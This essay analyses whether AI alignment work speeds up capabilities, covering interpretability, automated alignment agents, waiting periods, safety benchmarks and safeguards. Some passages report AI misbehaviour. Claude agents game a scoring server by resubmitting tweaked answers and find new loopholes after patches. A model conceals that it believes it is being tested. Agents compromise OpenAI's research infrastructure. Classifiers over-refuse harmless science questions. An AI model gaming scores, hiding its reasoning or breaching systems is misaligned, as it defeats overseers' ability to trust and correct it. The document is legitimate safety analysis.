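Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a more ambitious goal of controlling what a model learns from its training data. A model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang will also pick up the slang. Goodfire wants developers to see both lessons inside the model and keep only the arithmetic, so that they need less data and get fewer unwanted habits. It presents this as a way to improve training as well as alignment. Goodfire says its techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, two Goodfire leaders agreed that the techniques were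 immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training because the model might learn to fool the probe, leaving auditors without an independent way to check it. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make this harder, and Goodfire reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability methods for training and keeping others for testing. Nobody has shown that this would work for deception in a frontier model.

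Developers also use features to find out what training has done. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly strengthened features for line breaks, paragraph boundaries and the layout of reasoning steps. A model trained on one set of mathematics problems gained 13 points on another set when answers had to be in the required format, but only 3 under lenient marking. A developer who knew this would be less likely to mistake tidier answers for better reasoning. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in Ai2's models to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains.

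### How much frontier models owe to interpretability

No frontier model is publicly known to have become substantially more capable through interpretability. The documented uses inside leading companies are mostly for safety. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had shifted towards present-day safety work, including tracing the causes of misbehaviour and catching it during training.

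The spillover looks larger if interpretability includes any study of a network's internals. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* attributes "numerous fundamental improvements" to the study of attention sinks (tokens that draw a lot of attention while contributing little) and of unusually large internal values. This supports the usefulness of looking inside models, but it is weak evidence about declared alignment programmes, because much of that work is ordinary engineering analysis by people who never called it safety research.

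The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup. OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire over the summer while staff tried to work out how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards. Both reports suggest that OpenAI values interpretability for diagnosing misbehaviour, and neither mentions a gain in capability.

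There is little evidence from inside companies because they keep their architectures and training methods secret, and because an insight can be hard to trace even for the people who used it. An engineer might read about a circuit, change a training setting and never record the connection. Companies also have little reason to announce that their safety teams have sped up capabilities, while Goodfire has a commercial reason to stress how useful its methods are. Outsiders disagree about how hard it would be to use probes in frontier training. One safety researcher expected so much trouble that companies would do it only for a major gain, and another thought the code would take a few days to write.

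Secrecy could hide a moderate or recent gain from interpretability. A large gain from published work would be harder to hide for years, since developers of open models could use the same findings and often describe their training in detail. DeepSeek's account of R1, for example, attributes the model's reasoning to rewards for correct answers. Interpretability has therefore probably added little to capabilities so far, and much less than RLHF. This counts against treating every alignment programme as capability development, because B could have seen at the time that most interpretability teams were studying models rather than improving them. It is less reassuring about programmes that use their findings in training.

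## AI systems that do alignment research

Some alignment programmes aim to build AI systems that can do alignment research. Such a programme comes closer to MAIM's main red line than RLHF, process supervision or interpretability did, and it could cross that line by achieving its aim.

### OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it until mid-2027 to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In an interview that month (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023), Leike said the team would train "a roughly human-level alignment researcher that can work automatically" and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

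The first half of this plan depends on a capability that OpenAI did not have in 2023. The team could fairly reply that the rest of the company was already trying to build models that good, and that its own job was to make sure people could trust such a model with alignment research. If so, the team might have added little capability that OpenAI would not have gained anyway. But if the plan had succeeded on time, OpenAI would also have had a system capable of human-level AI research by mid-2027, and a rival would have cared about that whichever team had built it. The skills people need for alignment and capability research also overlap, and Leike particularly wanted to hire machine-learning researchers who had not worked much on alignment.

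OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured so far". This was a large share at the time, but the amount was fixed, so the share would shrink as the company's compute grew. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a fifth of its mid-2023 total would be less than 1% of its total three years later.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI still plans to automate alignment research, but the 2023 plan started with an alignment researcher, and the company now plans a general AI researcher that can do alignment as one of its jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated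 AI researcher by March 2028. It adds that such a researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

### Nine agents and an open problem

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he took part in a 2026 experiment in automated alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents an open alignment problem and let them work on it for five days.

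The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The goal is for the strong model to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The researchers measured this by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

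Here *w* is the weak teacher's score, *c* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and *s* is the strong model's score after learning only from the weak teacher. If *w* is 60%, *c* is 80%, and a new method achieves an *s* of 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where it could write code and train models. It could also post findings on a forum and share code with the other agents. The correct labels stayed outside the sandbox, and an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

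The researchers started each agent on a different broad line of research. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. The researchers didn't tell the agents how to work, because in earlier trials a fixed sequence of steps had led agents to start full training runs before checking whether an idea made sense.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers did not try to invent new methods. The agents also worked for a total of 800 hours, about seven times as many as two people working eight-hour days for a week, and could check their scores without limit. Their research was still inexpensive for what it achieved, at about $22 an hour.

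The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks and models. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too crude, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they were developed on.

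The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the programming problems, where they were supposed to learn from the weak teacher's labels, some agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting their predictions, changing one answer and resubmitting to see whether the score rose. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure about. When the researchers patched some loopholes, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

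### What carries over to capability research

Suppose state A's alignment team has nine such agents, and a manager reassigns them to make pretraining cheaper. The table's first two columns follow the Anthropic experiment, and the third describes this hypothetical use of the same agents.

| Step | Alignment task | Capability task |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Trust the weak teacher's label more when the strong model agrees with it | Train more on the documents a small model learns most from |
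| Write the code | Scripts to weight the data and fine-tune a model | Scripts to weight the data and pretrain a model |
| Run and monitor training | Find out from the logs why a run failed, fix the settings and restart | The same |
| Interpret results | Compare them with other agents' findings and choose the next experiment | The same |
| Score the method | Performance gap recovered | Prediction error on new text, for a fixed amount of computation |

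The manager would have to change the instructions and the scoring server but could keep the agents, sandboxes, forum and code storage. The agents' skills would carry over too, since the approaches they tried on the alignment problem included data filtering, distillation, new loss functions and combining several models, which engineers use to improve models for any purpose.

Some of the findings would also carry over to capabilities work. One of the agents' methods estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction, and retrains on the corrected labels. A company training a model on medical or legal questions could use this method to correct its many bad labels. The PGR score is based on accuracy, so a high score means that the strong model has become better at its task. The safety element is that the only teacher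 is weaker than the student. Wen and colleagues also point out that the agents' records of failed ideas would make good training data for future automated researchers.

The main differences are in the objective and the measure of success. Capability researchers have good measures that take few resources to use. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Alignment researchers rarely have comparable measures. They have no agreed way to score whether a model would behave honestly when it was sure nobody could check, and an agent that raised the model's score on a poor substitute might make the model better at seeming honest. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly because they could score the results, and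 they now expect designing good tests to be the bottleneck in alignment research.

Automated researchers are probably more useful for capability research than for alignment research, at least for now, because they do best when they can test hundreds of ideas against a reliable score, and capability research has more problems of that kind. Some alignment tasks would also carry over less well to capability research. For example, an agent that searched a finished model for hidden goals would need many of the same coding skills, but its findings would mostly be warnings about that one model.

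### How much research AI does now

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures in September 2026: how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Claude led about 26% of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but fully autonomous in none of the work that Anthropic measured.

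To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned a level of automation. The ratings could therefore be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The rise from 1% to 26% is more informative than either figure alone, if the same method produced both.

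The 26% figure covers AI research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Claude led a larger share of the safety work or of the capability work. Anthropic did report compute separately for AI development and safety research for one week in July. But it warns that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so this split is a poor guide to how much safety work it does.

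OpenAI's September announcement sorted agents' work by the kind of task, using six phases that run from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. A safety experiment would go through the same phases as any other. In mid-August, agents in the research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday a human did. People still set the priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken someone four to eight hours.

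OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, groups its measures under inputs, process and outputs, with no separate heading for safety research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Alignment and capability teams both need to monitor their training runs, so a safety team that made agents better at this would help the whole company.

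Outside evaluators have also found that AI is speeding up capability work. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The twofold figure is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

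None of this is intelligence recursion as MAIM defines it, because people still direct the research. But the companies are automating safety and capability research together, with the same models and often the same tools, so State B could not find a separate automated alignment programme to exempt.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has since tried to separate alignment research from capabilities research by restricting what its newest models may work on. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary waiting period. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. The wait is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan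 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that it could grow longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention, and suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The two-week wait applies only to capability research, so Anthropic's safety researchers can apparently use a new model straight away. In effect, this is a small exemption for Anthropic's own alignment work, and it would give alignment researchers a head start in putting each new model to work.

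The head start is modest because capability researchers can keep using the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), a member of that group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if Anthropic kept to the same wait throughout the transition to highly capable AI, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

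OpenAI had already seen how easily work moves between models. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, its reinforcement-learning teams used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models, but their use of other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

### What an outsider could check

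Some parts of a waiting period are fairly easy to verify if an independent auditor is inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file each model's hash with an auditor before the wait begins. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and it would almost certainly change if any weight did. The auditor could then compare the filing date with records of when staff first used that model. The hash would not reveal an unregistered model, so the auditor would also need to see what was running on the company's chips.

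The purpose of each use would be much harder to check. Suppose on the third day of a waiting period, the new model fixes a bug in software that both the safety team and the pretraining team use. On the fifth day, it helps alignment researchers find a better way to correct bad labels. On the fifteenth, the pretraining team adopts that method for the next model. Nobody has clearly broken the rule, but the new model has already done work that will improve its successor.

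The number of cases would also be a problem. Anthropic recorded more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August, according to IT之家. Its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and people review about 50 of them. An auditor would have to rely on AI to classify nearly all sessions as safety or capability work, and many sessions would serve both purposes.

The proposal in annawang's post avoids much of this difficulty by allowing only safety testing during the wait. An auditor would have fewer permitted activities to check, though the rule would also stop alignment researchers from using the new model as a research assistant. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests instead that companies release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Outsiders could then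 study the model, but still couldn't see what the company was doing with it.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the access that employees have. They could check dates, logs and compute, and question staff about doubtful cases, but they may not be able to show the evidence to anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". B would have the same problem with an alignment programme, because the records that would best show what the programme was doing might also help B's own companies catch up. Without those records, B would have to trust evaluators whom A had let in.

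Even people who follow Anthropic closely are unsure how to interpret its promises. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether this might be safetywashing, since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for later stages of training. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake delay. The American public can reasonably take comfort in that, but a rival government may doubt that it would learn the truth in time.

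Moving staff to safety work is easier to observe than moving AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 Anthropic staff were making such a move. This is evidence of sincerity, because it is a sacrifice for a company in a race. But it proves less than it seems to, because the staff could return to their earlier work within months.

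### Whether alignment can keep up without AI labour

Defenders of automated alignment research argue that there is no realistic alternative. If AI doubles the speed of capability research while alignment stays at human speed, each year of alignment research has to deal with two years' worth of capability gains at the old pace. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to test them, and that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. OpenAI also gives solving alignment as one of its reasons for automating research.

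On this view, a rule barring AI from alignment research because of possible spillovers could make everyone, including B, less safe. The companies would still use AI for capability research, and the spillover the rule prevented would be small compared with the capability gains they were already pursuing deliberately.

Critics reply that AI labour speeds up both kinds of research. If it doubles the pace of each, alignment is no closer to keeping up with the work it has to do. Alignment may also speed up less than capability research because its results are harder to score. It gains ground only if it gets a larger share of the labour, or if companies hold capability research back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts part of this argument and calls for slower capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks many years are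 needed to make the risks very small, even allowing for companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

Another difficulty is trusting the AI systems that do the research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce alignment breakthroughs, while many safety experts fear the process itself. An untrustworthy AI researcher could provide a training method that looked sound but left its successor misaligned. The Anthropic experiment offers milder evidence of the problem, since its agents repeatedly exploited the scoring system just to get a higher score. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company says it doesn't yet know how to reach fully recursive self-improvement safely.

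Wen and colleagues have a partial answer. The agents' ideas were still understandable, and checking them took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have. People can also test a method on new data, which is how the team learned that some results did not transfer. The researchers expect checking to get harder if agents optimize only for scores, and suggest training them to produce work that people can follow.

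That seems a good case for automating well-defined alignment problems while people choose the questions and check the answers. Such a programme would also not cross MAIM's red line. But checking takes time, and the defenders' main argument is that human researchers are already too slow. The more closely an alignment programme has to match the speed of automated capability research, the more reason there is to remove people from it, and without them it would be a recursion.

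## Safety work that added little capability

RLHF, process supervision and induction heads are a biased sample of safety research, because people usually cite them as examples of safety work that improved AI. To judge alignment research in general, a rival such as state B would also need to know about the safety work that left capabilities unchanged or reduced them. Comparing safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks across many models provides some evidence, and measuring how much particular safety methods reduce capabilities provides more direct evidence.

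### A capabilities score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. Safetywashing means presenting a capability improvement as a safety advance, deliberately or not. If a safety score rises whenever models get bigger, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

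The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by giving each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it is its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capabilities score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

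Here is the calculation for five invented models, with two capability tests and two safety tests. Higher safety scores are better.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 12 | −1.87 | 30 | 70 |
| Q | 50 | 20 | −1.08 | 35 | 75 |
| R | 60 | 44 | 0.29 | 50 | 50 |
| S | 70 | 36 | 0.50 | 45 | 60 |
| T | 80 | 68 | 2.15 | 60 | 40 |

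On the common scale, T's 80 in knowledge becomes 1.41 and its 68 in mathematics becomes 1.63. When there are only two tests and they rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, so T's capabilities score is (1.41 + 1.63) / √2 = 2.15. The Spearman correlation for *n* models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness quiz puts the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that R and S change places. That makes Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. For resistance to flattery, the rank differences are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4. Their squares add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, or −80%. A developer who wanted a better result on the quiz could simply train a stronger model, but the stronger models in this example give in to flattery more.

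### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizes everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
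| Handles language problems chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives replies that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Shows fewer social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
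| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

Whether more capable models were also more robust, meaning better able to withstand inputs meant to make them fail, depended on the test. They did better on older tests with altered or unusually tricky text, but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary pictures correlated strongly with accuracy on naturally confusing ones (97.9%) but negatively with resistance to pictures that an algorithm had altered to fool them (−41.8%).

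The result for WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, was strongly negative because the researchers counted correct answers against safety, and a model with more general knowledge also knows more about pathogens. The figures for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, at −81.1% and −86.0%. Removing this knowledge therefore works against the general trend of capability research.

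Whether a safety property seems to track capability can depend on the formula used to measure it. RMS calibration error compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, also penalizes uncertainty. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an RMS error of zero. But the Brier score adds a term equal to confidence times one minus confidence, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

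GPQA shows how a safety project can end up serving capability research. Its creators wrote very difficult science questions so that researchers could run "realistic scalable oversight experiments". Developers now report GPQA scores as evidence of capability when they release models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as half of its capability measure when auditing other safety benchmarks. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, has also been used to measure both alignment and capability. Ren and colleagues classed it as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1% correlation with general capability, while *PropensityBench* (2025) used it as the measure of general capability. A good test helps capability teams see what works, but this spillover is much smaller than that from a new training method.

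Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons for safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research. A warning from a benchmark's creators may not prevent this. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with a clear answer, which its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure, although scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

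### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation between general capabilities and scores on a safety benchmark shows that more capable models do better on the benchmark. It doesn't show whether research on that safety property makes models more capable, which is the question here. A team could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training it to stop repeating misconceptions, without improving its mathematics at all. Nor does a low correlation show that the research won't add capability. Researchers might reduce sycophancy by building a better reward model, and a capability team could then use the same technique.

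Ren and colleagues sometimes claim more than their data show. They write that many methods for scalable oversight "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". The history of process supervision is some evidence for this, but correlations between test scores can't establish it. They also left out interpretability, the field that produced H3, because it lacked established benchmarks. Their study came before companies began to automate much of their research, so it doesn't cover the programmes closest to intelligence recursion.

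There were only 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier. With so few, an ordinary 95% margin of error around a correlation of 20% runs from roughly −20% to 55%. The true margin is wider because many of the models came from the same families. The largest correlations are safe from this problem, but the smaller ones could easily change with a different set of models.

Wang and colleagues ran into this difficulty. Among their first seven models, those that recognized harmless behaviour more reliably seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random sets of seven models from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

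### Later tests

In the most extensive follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. These results support the 2024 finding for both positive and negative correlations. The pattern also held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

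But Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. A shared format may explain some of the 2024 results, since TruthfulQA, GPQA and most of the benchmarks behind the capabilities score are multiple-choice tests. It can't explain the MT-Bench result, because that benchmark uses a language model to grade written replies.

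Other studies suggest that more capable models know more but often behave no better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safe choices. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional chances to blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, but the correlation between capability and good behavior weakened from −44% to −16% once the sample reached 40 models.

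The gap persists in recent models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored models on their capability in handling human-rights scenarios and on how well they avoided harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. A company that wants better conduct apparently can't rely on capability research to produce it, so it has to work on conduct separately. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the 2024 paper, advises safety researchers to choose problems that scale does not solve.

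### Removing hazardous knowledge

Training a model with and without a safety method makes it easier to establish the method's effect on capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a method that keeps dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. More than 90% of the documents passed a quick keyword search, and the fuller version of the filter then used a small classifier to select which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

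The filtered models had much less knowledge of hazardous biology, and further training on the subject did not easily restore it. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and the 53 non-biology subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The team also tried circuit-breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and found a similarly small effect on general ability.

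These were small models with modest training, so filtering might weaken a frontier model more. A biologist would also notice losses that a general test misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that removing whole documents can throw out too much good text, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. Still, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), frontier developers increasingly filter their training data, which suggests that they find the losses tolerable. An engineer could use much the same software to select better training text, but developers were already filtering for quality, so the safety work probably added very little capability that they would not have gained anyway.

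### Misuse classifiers

Another way to prevent misuse is to monitor a model's conversations with a second system, without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block exchanges that seem likely to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

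The system hinders scientists much more than that average indicates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both refusals and computation by checking conversations in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity screens every conversation using very little computation, and a more computationally intensive system examines only the suspicious ones. The refusal rate on real traffic fell to 0.05%. The new system needed a fortieth of the computation of a simpler design, which used about 50% more than the original classifiers. If the original added 23.7% to the computation, the new one adds roughly 1%.

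Safeguards may still hinder specialists more than that. *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them, but it also didn't refuse any toxins. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August because too many had stopped legitimate work. Anthropic continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology.

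A classifier of this kind does not make the model more capable, but it could still have commercial value. With a cheap classifier, a company can sell a model that it would otherwise hold back because it might help someone make a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues say that the cost of the first version limited its practical use, so making it cheaper may have helped Anthropic's business as well as its safeguards. Nielsen described the same commercial effect for RLHF, and benchmarks would not measure it.

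### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the drawback of this method back to image classifiers, which became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Safety training can make AI agents much worse at ordinary tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026) trained two small open models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with, then gave them 97 ordinary tasks with no attack. Qwen3-4B completed 60 of the tasks before the training and between 48 and 59 afterwards, depending on the training method and data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 39 to between 15 and 29. Reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised fine-tuning in every case.

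Safety training can also weaken reasoning models. The survey describes an experiment in which the dataset that made a model safer also reduced its general ability more. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes to avoid this form of the alignment tax with moderately difficult examples and rewards that software can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents to the training data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

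Lower test scores don't rule out a capability spillover, though. RLHF made InstructGPT worse on several benchmarks, but it also made the model do what customers wanted, and it became the most commercially important safety method so far. Data filters, misuse classifiers and adversarial training are better candidates for low-spillover work because they mostly stop a model from doing things.

### Famous spillovers and forgotten results

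None of this shows what share of safety research has improved capabilities. The finding that about half of safety benchmarks track capability applies only to the tests themselves. A list of well-known cases doesn't show the share either, because methods become famous when they end up in popular products, so the list would leave out those that changed nothing outside their own field.

Judging by the cases people remember could greatly overstate how often safety research has capability spillovers. Suppose researchers finish 200 safety projects and 10 of them have substantial spillovers. A few years later, people who follow the field remember 8 of those 10, but only 5 of the other 190. Spillovers then appear in 8 of the 13 remembered projects, or 62%, when the true rate is 5%.

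Failed projects are especially easy to forget. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology, expecting it to suppress the real knowledge. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests of hazardous knowledge. They reported this in a short section of a paper known for its successful filter. Other teams may never write up such a result, and a method that nobody adopts is unlikely to improve anyone's products.

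Secrecy biases the recorded rate of spillover downward. If companies had quietly benefited from 30 of the 190 projects that seemed to have no spillover, the true rate would be 20%. The rate also depends on what counts as safety research. It would be higher if the count included everything that safety teams publish, because some of that is ordinary capability work.

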